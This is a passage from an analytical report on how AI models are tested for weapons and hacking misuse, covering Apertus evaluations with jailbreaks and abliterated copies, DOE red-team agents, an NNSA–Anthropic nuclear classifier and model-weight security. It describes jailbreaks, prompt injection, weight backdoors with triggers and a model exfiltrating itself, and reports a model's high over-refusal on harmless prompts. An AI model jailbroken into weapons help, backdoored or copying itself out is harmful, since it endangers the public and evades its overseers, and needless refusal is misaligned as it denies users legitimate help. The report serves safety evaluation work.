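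One of its tests was HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests in eight categories, from biological weapons to copyright. Some requests are direct, and others use human-written jailbreaks. The score is the percentage of requests that succeed, so lower is better.

| Model | Overall | Direct requests | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
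| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B (fully open) | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

When a user asked directly for something harmful, the 70B model complied less than half as often as Llama 3.3, but jailbreaks worked on it more than a third of the time. Eight of the 11 fully open models from other developers did better overall. This is roughly what one would expect, since the team had chosen not to pursue jailbreak resistance. HarmBench measures whether a model complies, not whether its answer would work, so these results provide little evidence about how dangerous the model is.

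The manual tests measure more directly whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The team jailbroke the model and posed as a moderately sophisticated user trying to make an indiscriminate weapon at home. The model produced fragments of instructions that would look credible to the general public, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues judged that none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than other quickly accessible sources.

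A second test reversed the task by giving the model procedures that experts recognise as dangerous and asking what would result. In every language tested, the model gave generic safety warnings and never identified a procedure as useful for a weapon. This is a useful check because a model that can't recognise a working method probably can't supply one. The drawback is that such a model also can't identify when to refuse help with a weapons procedure.

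The team also tested whether the model would produce useful military tactics, and found nothing detailed enough to matter. It calls this category "dual use", a narrower meaning than any of the legal ones. Further manual tests covered disinformation in less common languages, false medical claims and statements about private people. The model's resistance to medical falsehoods was weaker in the less common languages, but overall the team found no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release".

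That conclusion is plausible for a model of this ability, but outsiders can't check much of it. The published account gives a scenario and a task for the weapons tests, but not the number of prompts, a scoring scale or a threshold. The comparison with "other rapidly accessible sources" was the testers' own judgement, since no group attempted the task without the model. The multilingual safety benchmark covered only 12 languages, while the training data included 1,811.

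### Apertus 1.5

For the next version, the project kept the same reasoning but made the procedure much more formal. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of safety work. The team first trains the model for ordinary use, with about 16,000 refusal examples among 3.7 million training samples. It then runs standard benchmarks. Finally, it tests every release candidate by hand and lets outsiders test it too. A single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release, and the safety lead makes a recommendation that informs the decision.

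The team made an abliterated copy of each candidate, with its refusal behavior removed, and tested both this copy and the normal one for misuse in areas such as weapons, military knowledge, disinformation and child sexual abuse. With the normal copy, testers held long conversations in which they pretended to have harmless motives. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they included as an example of a less common language with a different alphabet.

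The abliterated models gave realistic-looking weapon recipes, but Xu and colleagues report that none had enough information for someone to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. They attribute the failures to "concept collapse", apparently a tendency to blur distinct ideas together. Neither the normal nor the abliterated models gave useful military information. The normal models refused less often in Serbian, but the team didn't think this changed the overall conclusion.

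The weapons test excluded biological and nuclear weapons because the team assumed an attacker working at home, who would lack the equipment or components to make them. Even so, the table of risks at the end of the report marks the whole category, which includes biological and nuclear weapons, as "evaluated". The exclusion is defensible for a medium-sized general model, but it wouldn't be for a biology model, because many of that model's users would have the equipment.

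Three outside organisations received early access to the candidates, including the abliterated copies:

- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested offensive hacking. It found limited usefulness, well below that of other common open-weight models. It also found that the model was too unreliable at producing structured output to automate attacks.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed overall risk and took part in the hacking evaluation. The Apertus security team judged that none of the reported findings increased risk.
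- Spiez Laboratory, the federal government's centre for protection against CBRN threats, received access to evaluate weapons capabilities. The project has published no finding from it.

The last of these matters most, because Spiez has expertise that a university AI team lacks, but the published weapons results are the project's own. Spiez may have reported back privately, and its view may be in the full manual review, which the project makes available on request. The project reasonably keeps the detailed test criteria private because they could help an attacker, but it could publish a one-line summary of Spiez's verdict without that risk.

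Orange's finding about structured output also shows the limit of abliteration. Fine-tuning often improves skills like producing output in a fixed format. The project trained Apertus 1.5 only in basic tool use and didn't design it for agent work, so a hostile user has room to improve it. The published tests don't include a version fine-tuned for hacking or weapons work.

The benchmarks let outsiders compare the two versions. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and guessing would score about 25%. In this later set of tests, the scores were:

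| Model | HarmBench, attack success (%) | WMDP, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5 | 53.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 54.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 57.1 |

Apertus 1.5 refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor and scores slightly higher on tests of hazardous knowledge. The added knowledge matters more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. However, the 70B model's hazardous-knowledge score is still just below that of Llama 3.3, whose weights were already public. The refusals are also inconsistent, as the 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of jailbreaks.

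Alignment can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On a set of prompts designed to look harmful, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% early in post-training to 81.5% after alignment. Some of those prompts do deserve a refusal, so 81.5% isn't purely an error rate. But ordinary users have to put up with the extra caution even though a determined attacker can remove it.

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". This is a change of emphasis from version 1.0, where safety was supposed to come from the choice of training data. The defence lasts only as long as the model lacks the capabilities needed for misuse, and the project is working to make each version more capable. A later Apertus could therefore fail the same test even if its safeguards were no worse.

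The team acknowledges that some of its checks were partial or missing. It tested for dangerous health advice but not financial, legal or electoral advice. For suicide and self-harm, it relied on a few HarmBench items and chose not to report its manual tests because it couldn't guarantee that they measured the right thing. It covered non-violent crime only minimally, and it ran out of time to add a benchmark on how people relate to the model.

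Manual testing also found faults that nobody had been looking for. Users of version 1.0 had reported that the model began repeating itself in long conversations, especially when the language changed, and the team turned those reports into an automated measure. With version 1.5, testers found that the model sometimes claimed another company had made it.

### AuroraGPT

Argonne's AuroraGPT is the closest DOE counterpart to Apertus, but much less is public about how the laboratory tests it for misuse. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), an Argonne slide deck, describes an internally funded project to build a series of increasingly powerful models for science. The team planned to use about 100 million scientific papers, and its collection also included databases of chemical compounds and proteins. A model trained on this material could learn more about hazardous chemistry and biology than one trained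 mainly on web pages, so testing it for dangerous knowledge would be especially informative.

Argonne National Laboratory's web page *Evaluation and Safety* describes the project's group for this work, which has 17 people under Franck Cappello of Argonne, with Sandeep Madireddy of Argonne and Bo Li of the University of Chicago as co-leaders. The group's stated aims include improving safety evaluation in specialised areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. They also include working with other laboratories, universities and companies to build safety frameworks that would combine attack and defence exercises with alignment and filtering.

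Most of the work the group presents measures scientific skill. It includes a set of 4,425 multiple-choice astronomy questions and a coding benchmark of 80 research problems split into 338 parts. The group has also published a method for evaluating a model as a research assistant, which combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems, supervised research tasks and observation of real use. Observing researchers at work is the part closest to an uplift study, but its purpose is to learn how well models help with science.

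Thakur names WMDP and two trustworthiness benchmarks among the project's safety tests but shows no scores from them. Neither the slides nor the group's page gives a result on weapons or hacking for any version of AuroraGPT. The group may have such results and keep them internal. Publishing them was also less urgent in September 2025, because Argonne was offering four versions of the model through a service open only to its own staff and the users of its computing facility. But the project also intended to provide models for the wider scientific community to adapt, and those users would need to know what the tests found. Thakur lists promoting responsible AI practices "where we can figure them out" among the intended outcomes.

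### The Proving Ground

DOE's ModCon consortium has built a shared testing system, the Genesis Mission Proving Ground. Its leader, Stefan Wild, told Berkeley Lab (2026) that the system evaluates and tracks models and agent workflows on many customisable measures.

A team supplies a model and a benchmark, which consists of tasks, data and measures of success. Software runs the model on the tasks, logs what happens and calculates scores. It also flags anomalous answers, rare cases and violations of constraints, such as a prediction that breaks a physical law. Experts can review the output, and the scores can go on a leaderboard. Staff ran the whole process on the American Science Cloud at a hackathon in April 2026, according to *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026). A month later, software could extract the information for a model's card, but nobody had yet connected that step to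 the shared catalogue.

The leaderboard's example benchmarks cover scientific coding, physics reasoning, particle accelerators, chip design and image analysis. None of them covers misuse, and the safety group's attack agents don't measure uplift either.

The Proving Ground could still supply part of a dual-use evaluation, especially for models that don't converse. For a surrogate for inertial-fusion simulation, a sensible threat scenario would involve a state programme with trained physicists trying to design something it couldn't otherwise design. The comparison group would use public codes, and a trusted simulator would score the results. A scientific-validity test already measures how accurate the surrogate is and where it stops being accurate, which is one of the main questions in such an evaluation.

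The software can't supply the scenario, the comparison group or the threshold. Somebody has to decide which attacker matters and how much help from the model is too much. Corley and the Department of Energy describe the evaluation group's job as assessing robustness, reproducibility, generalisability and scientific validity, and no public document assigns those decisions to it. A hazardous-knowledge test could run on the same software, though its questions and scores might not belong on a shared leaderboard.

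### What a small manual test can show

A small manual test can find danger but is poor at ruling it out. One complete, working answer from an abliterated model is enough to justify stopping a release, and an expert may find one in an afternoon. If *n* independent attempts all fail, however, a rule of thumb is that the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 6%. This estimate also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. Skilled testers may do better than most attackers, but they may still overlook an approach that one of thousands of downloaders will try.

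Manual tests of this kind also tend to judge answers one at a time. A novice may gain more from an hour of conversation in which the model corrects mistakes and suggests what to try next than from any single recipe. In Amazon's study, participants held about 19 conversations with the model for every plan they wrote with it. An expert who finds a recipe incomplete can't easily tell how far a persistent beginner would get with the same model. The Apertus team did use long conversations, but its testers were posing as attackers and already knew what a good answer would look like.

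A controlled study addresses this by measuring the people who use the model, but it takes a lot of work. Amazon's participants spent roughly 3,900 hours on about 700 plans, and at least four experts graded each plan, for a total of at least 2,800 reviews. Corley lists eight people in ModCon's safety group. They could not run such a study for every model, and it would make no sense to run one for a weather model.

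Controlled studies can miss real gains too. Amazon's treatment groups had 35 to 49 people in each domain. If plan scores varied with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, comparing 45 people who had the model with 90 who didn't would give a standard error of about 3.7 points. A real gain of five points would usually go undetected, and the 10% rule would have discounted it anyway. "No material uplift" in the biological domain means that the study found no large, consistent improvement in written plans, though the model may still have helped.

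For Apertus 1.5, the small test was probably enough. The manual results agree with the other evidence. Orange found the model weaker at hacking than common open-weight models, and the model's score for hazardous knowledge was close to that of a model that was already public. Publishing it therefore probably gave attackers little they lacked. This reasoning depends on equal or better models already being public, so it wouldn't apply to a laboratory model with unique training data or the best performance in its field.

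A government laboratory could run a test that falls between an afternoon of prompting and a 527-person study. It could put the same questions to its own model with the refusals removed, to the best comparable public model and to a person with a search engine. Experts could grade the answers without knowing which was which, against a threshold written down beforehand. If the model holds rare data, the laboratory should also fine-tune a copy for the harmful task and include it in the comparison. This test would supply the comparison, scoring and threshold that are missing from the published Apertus weapons tests, though it wouldn't measure how much a novice gains over days of use.

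## Red-teaming, and the laboratories as testers of commercial models

A fixed test uses the same questions for every model and produces a score, so a team can compare different models or versions of one model. It can only find problems that its author thought of. In red-teaming, the testers adapt to the model's responses, as a real attacker would. They may discover a fault that nobody had anticipated, but two red teams can get different results from the same model, so their findings are poorly suited to ranking models.

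Some software falls between red-teaming and fixed tests. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for Genesis Mission teams, lists three open-source "harnesses" that run attacks automatically. One of them scans a model with a library of stored probes, which is in effect a fixed test made of hostile questions. DOE warns teams that no single harness covers every attack and tells them not to rely on a scan that no human reviews. It also tells them to check where a harness sends their data, because some send it to a vendor by default. OpenAI bought one of the three, Promptfoo, in 2026, so DOE suggests that teams evaluating OpenAI models consider adding an independent harness.

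### Misuse, attacks on the model, and scientific failure

People use "red-teaming" for at least three kinds of search. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to advise the operators of a power grid.

- **Misuse by users:** someone with permission to use the model asks it how to cause a blackout. The user is the attacker.
- **Attacks on the model:** an outsider corrupts the training data, or hides instructions in a document that the model will read. The user is the victim.
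- **Scientific failure:** nobody attacks anything, but a storm pushes the grid into a state unlike the training data, and the model makes a confident, wrong forecast. The testing is "adversarial" only because testers look for such cases on purpose.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Preventing scientific failure can even make misuse worse. A weapons-relevant model that stays accurate under extreme conditions and estimates its own uncertainty accurately is more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to build a weapon. A laboratory therefore can't treat robustness results as evidence that a model is safe to publish.

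When commercial frontier labs red-team a model for weapons risks, they are looking for misuse. Government laboratory programmes more often use the term "red-teaming" for testing a model's resistance to attack or looking for scientific failures. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a study of how DOE could use these models, divides adversarial use into attacks on a model and use of the model as a weapon. Its examples of the second are phishing, deepfakes, malicious code and other cyber threats. They don't include help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is surprising in advice to the department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

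The study also treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as the same thing. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer the model is supposed to refuse, whereas in a prompt injection, text from someone else makes the model act against the user. A team that merges the two could test thoroughly against hostile documents without testing what a hostile user could learn from the model.

In Recommendation 3-3, the committee says DOE should "explore strategies for artificial intelligence assurance, red teaming, and development of countermeasures". Assurance means checking that a model is reliable, safe and trustworthy throughout its life. The committee describes red-teaming as a cybersecurity method in which testers simulate real attacks to find weaknesses. The recommendation is weak because DOE could satisfy "explore" by holding a workshop. It doesn't name a tester, set a threshold or specify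 what should follow a bad result.

The committee was firmer about scientific failure. It concluded that the established methods for checking simulations don't carry over directly to foundation models, and said DOE should lead the development of new ones. It also described testing a model connected to a controller and measuring how often the system breaks its constraints and how badly it performs in the worst case. This can reveal problems that a test of single forecasts would miss, since a small error can grow once a controller acts on it.

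The laboratories also have good reason to worry about attacks on their models. In a demonstration Corley described from the April 2026 hackathon, a researcher typed one sentence asking for a training run on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the program, logged in, moved the files, ran the job and reported the result in under two minutes. An agent like this holds credentials and reads material that other people wrote, so a successful attack could expose a laboratory's data or waste its computing time.

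DOE's guide deals mostly with this kind of risk. It lists nine minimum tests for a system that a team wants to share or put into operation. These include checking that the system can't reach another project's data, stops at its cost limits, and gives acceptable results on representative scientific tasks. None of the nine checks whether an authorised user could get the system's help in causing serious harm. The guide comes closest when it warns that outputs describing "export-controlled or dual-use methods" may need review before publication.

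### ModCon's safety agents

ModCon, the Department of Energy's model-building consortium, has automated much of its red-teaming with software agents. The department's April 2026 slides show the agents working in sequence, starting with the fingerprinting agent.

| Agent | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Source code, architecture and weights, instructions for running the model, sample inputs and outputs, and information on its design, training and purpose | A structured dossier, compiled with language models |
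| Uncertainty | The dossier | A baseline estimate of how uncertain the model's outputs are |
| Red and blue team | The dossier | Vulnerabilities, with attempts to exploit them and defend against them |
| Explainability | The dossier | Help in understanding how the model works on given inputs and outputs |

The model team runs the agents itself and receives their report. It can run them on a laptop, in its automated build process, or in a full testing environment, which should give the most realistic analysis.

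Every step after the first depends on the dossier. If a team's documentation leaves out a dataset the model was trained on, the other agents may never get that information. The slides name only the team that built the model as a reader of the report. That's fine for finding faults during development, but an outsider would want someone other than the developers to have run the tests.

The slides don't define "vulnerability", but the stated aim of the red and blue team agents is to make the model more secure, which suggests the term refers to attacks on the model. The uncertainty and explainability agents deal with scientific failure. No agent is described as judging misuse. The dossier already covers a model's purpose and training, so the group could probably add an agent that flags models for a human dual-use review, though someone would still have to test the flagged models.

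Adversarial evaluation ranked third among 13 research needs in ModCon's survey of its model teams. The ranking depended mainly on how many teams put a need first. The slides don't explain what the teams meant by "adversarial evaluation". Most of the 16 early teams work on physics, engineering or computing, and only one works mainly on biology, so they more likely meant testing for robustness than for misuse.

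Published results are much harder to find than tools. By May 2026 the safety group had a code repository on a DOE server, but none of the six live demonstrations from the April hackathon featured the group's agents, and the consortium's list of what had and hadn't worked contained no red-team findings. DOE's public overview of ModCon includes "independent scientific evaluation" and assurance among the consortium's aims but reports no adversarial results. Teams may well have unpublished results, and they have good reason to withhold details of a flaw that nobody has fixed. They could still publish how many models they had attacked and how many had needed changes.

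### Oak Ridge's security centre

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a specialised group for this work, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER). In an early account of the group's priorities, Inside Defense reported that its experts considered the most pressing risks to be attacks on AI systems that corrupt training data or exploit existing vulnerabilities.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader programme that covers the model, hardware, software, data suppliers and the people who run a system. The centre's Photon tool uses very large computers to look for vulnerabilities, and its Lantern tool is an interactive set of adversarial tests. Staff can also use Frontier, the laboratory's exascale supercomputer, to probe a model many times in parallel, which helps them find rare failures. If a fault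 appears once in 100,000 attempts, a person typing prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a million automated attempts should produce about ten examples.

The centre's nonproliferation work evaluates weaknesses in the AI that inspectors use to monitor and detect nuclear activity, such as ways someone could fool it. It doesn't test whether a chatbot would help a person build a weapon. The laboratory's overview shows that Oak Ridge has the equipment and expertise to test AI for weaknesses, but it gives no findings for any DOE-built foundation model.

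### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

DOE's best-documented misuse testing was of models it didn't build. In April 2024 NNSA, DOE's nuclear-weapons arm, began working with Anthropic to assess whether the company's Claude models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff red-teamed the models in a secure environment for a year. NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, and announced it in August 2025.

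The work went in five steps:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate a larger set of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. This avoided using customers' real conversations.
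4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the system using NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures are good, but the last one depends on the mix of prompts. If every error was a concerning prompt that the tool missed, an overall error rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 5.2% imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, which would mean roughly 80 benign prompts. No false alarms in 80 benign prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

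Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where almost all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and raise 999 false alarms, so a reviewer would see more than ten harmless conversations for every concerning one.

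Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations as a group, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the company hasn't given a detection rate for real traffic. A rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many concerning conversations the classifier missed.

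The percentages measure how well the classifier recognises dangerous conversations, not uplift, and Anthropic's account has no figures for what NNSA's testers obtained from Claude. The classifier also works only on a service that the developer controls. If DOE wanted to publish a language model's weights, it could reuse NNSA's red-teaming experience, but the classifier would protect only the copies that DOE hosted itself.

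NNSA had a second interest in the work, because it is also a customer for the commercial models it tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that the three NNSA laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, are already integrating AI into their research.

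It is unclear whether, or how much, NNSA still red-teams Claude for nuclear risk. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that there would be a phase-out period. Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute might affect the classifier partnership. Anthropic was still on DOE's list of Genesis partners in April, the month of the Claude Code demonstration. In June the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described recent cooperation between the company and US agencies on finding vulnerabilities.

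### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Testing no longer depends on one partnership. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. Its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in late 2024. The taskforce includes experts from the Energy and Defense departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce's original subjects included radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, and cybersecurity. Ten national laboratories joined, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024).

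By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which tests for nuclear risks would often need. Evaluators from across government can take part, but NIST doesn't say what the DOE laboratories contributed to any particular evaluation.

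Executive Order 14409 has since moved the cyber part of this work towards the NSA but left nuclear testing where it was.

### Why the questions and answers may be secret

Much information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, a US legal category for information that is classified from the moment it exists. This makes it difficult to publish an ordinary benchmark. A precise question can reveal which problems weapon designers find important. Publishing a marking scheme would be worse, because the public literature contains both true and false claims about weapons, and a scheme written by people who know the answers would show which are true. Detailed results would show a potential proliferator which model to use and what to ask it.

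Models can be tested publicly on nuclear topics if the test avoids these subjects. Amazon's uplift study, for example, used a scenario about acquiring and smuggling material, which presumably let the graders judge plans without discussing weapon design.

NNSA and Anthropic partly avoided the problem by sharing indicators instead of secrets. Any indicator too sensitive to share presumably stayed out of both the classifier and its test. If so, the 94.8% score means that the classifier catches most prompts of the kinds NNSA could describe to Anthropic.

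Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a careful test from a poor one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection to the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409, because the NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes using federally funded research centres with cleared staff as independent assessors. They could check the work without publishing the questions.

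The government has withheld more than the test questions, however. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an NSA official who wanted access to "all" AI models did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued amid criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models. A weapon-design question may have to stay secret for decades, but it's harder to see why the number of tests, the type of tester or a general verdict would.

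### Do the laboratories test their own models in the same way?

No public document shows NNSA or CAISI testing a DOE-built foundation model for weapons misuse before its release, though they may have done so privately. Public documents do show that the laboratories have people and methods suited to such testing. Pacific Northwest belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce and employs five of the eight people in ModCon's safety group. Argonne's AuroraGPT team lists a hazardous-knowledge benchmark among its tests but hasn't published scores.

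A DOE language model could go through every step in the public documents without a nuclear-weapons expert trying to misuse it. CAISI is assigned to work on commercial AI systems, and a model built by a national laboratory isn't clearly one. ModCon's agents are available to DOE's model teams, but they look mainly for attacks and scientific faults.

For many laboratory models this is reasonable. NNSA's experience with chatbots has little bearing on a weather model, or even on a fusion surrogate. Models tuned on classified weapons data raise other concerns. The National Academies committee emphasised keeping information from staff who don't need to know it, and preventing designers from relying too heavily on a model's advice.

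The case for NNSA-style testing is strongest for a general scientific language model that a laboratory plans to publish. The committee says DOE's data are one of the department's main advantages over companies, so a laboratory model might contain information that no commercial model does.

The Swiss Apertus project used this kind of expertise by giving the government's Spiez Laboratory early access to version 1.5. DOE could do the same by having NNSA staff red-team another laboratory's model. It could publish only that the test took place and whether the staff objected to release.

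An NNSA review would be more independent than a model team's own test, but NNSA is also part of DOE. The department also partners with the companies whose models it helps to test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the 26 initial members of the Genesis consortium. An unfavorable result could affect a supplier if the model is commercial, or delay one of DOE's own projects if a laboratory built it.

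## Protecting the weights

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, a laboratory can hold it back only if nobody has already taken a copy. Weight security, the protection of a model's weights against theft, leakage and tampering, has three aims:

- secrecy, so that nobody gets a copy without permission
- integrity, so that nobody alters the weights
- control of use, so that only approved people can run the model, whether or not they could copy it

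A developer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at commercial frontier labs. People who reach a model this way can ask it questions, but they don't get its weights. Once a model is published, its weights are no longer secret, but everyone who downloads them still depends on their integrity.

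### What needs protecting if the model will be public anyway

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) saw no further value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. That is right about the finished weights, but a leak before publication puts the model out before the laboratory has decided whether to release it, possibly while tests are still running.

Training also leaves other copies behind. The software periodically saves a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. If the laboratory publishes the final model, most checkpoints are little use to a thief, because they are weaker versions of a model that is already free. They matter when the laboratory changed its plans. Suppose a team trains a biology model, decides it should not have included virus genomes in the training data, and retrains without them. The dangerous first model is still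 on disk after the safe one is published.

Laboratories should also consider the security of copies made for safety testing. The Apertus project's abliterated copies, which were edited to remove refusals, add little risk once the original weights are public, because anyone can make the same edit. But if testers fine-tune a copy on weapons data to measure the worst-case risk, anyone who steals it benefits from their data and expertise. The laboratory should delete that copy or guard it more closely than the model it is about to publish.

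Model versions tuned on sensitive data stay sensitive whatever happens to the parent model, because anyone who holds the tuned weights may be able to extract some of that data.

Tampering is the risk that publication makes worse, because an attacker who alters the weights just before release reaches every user at once. The attacker could insert a backdoor, a change that leaves the model behaving normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger. A backdoored model for power-grid operators could pass all its tests, since benchmarks are unlikely to contain the trigger, and then give bad advice when the trigger appears.

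The usual defence against tampering is to calculate a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and sign it with a key that only the laboratory holds. Users can then confirm that they have the file the laboratory signed. This doesn't help if an attacker altered the weights before they were signed, so the laboratory also has to control who can write to the checkpoints. It also doesn't help if someone poisoned the training data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to isolate and screen outside data, but acknowledges that there is no reliable way to detect such attacks yet.

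A slide deck from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists "signed artifacts" among the minimum controls for AI workflows that a team has validated and runs repeatedly. The Department of Energy's public description of its model card covers a model's provenance and computing environment but doesn't mention a hash or signature, though teams may well add one.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

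| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
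| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

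RAND left integrity out of its security levels, so a laboratory could reach a high level and still know little about whether someone had tampered with its weights. Tampering is the main concern for a model the laboratory plans to publish.

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 fills part of this gap. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its central idea is the "weight enclave", a group of machines inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave sits in one building, runs only approved and signed code, and has hardware that caps outgoing traffic. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The standard also treats an AI model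 that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences for a later version.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels to training techniques, which are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. They accept that a developer might protect its weights at SL4 and its techniques only at SL2. A research laboratory whose staff publish their methods can hardly avoid a split like this.

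According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, frontier AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. An amateur with a capable agent may therefore be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from professionals. A system that deserved an SL2 rating in 2024 may not deserve one now, even if the system hasn't changed.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

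A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief can send it out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate gives a security team many chances to notice a theft that might otherwise finish before the team has read the first alert.

Egress limits cap the data that can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. If the cap is in hardware, an attacker who has taken over all the software still can't lift it.

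One megabit per second is also enough for hundreds of conversations at once. At about four bytes per token, it carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, and compression would increase that. It would not be enough for heavy scientific use. ModCon's run of Llama 3.3 on Aurora processed about 670,000 tokens a second. If all of that were output leaving the building, it would need about 21 megabits per second uncompressed, and at that rate a terabyte could be sent out in just over four days.

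RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused almost no inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. For government laboratories, whether the limits are worthwhile depends mainly on the size of the model. The table assumes two bytes per parameter for the middle two models (language and genome) and four for the small scientific models.

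| Model | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days |
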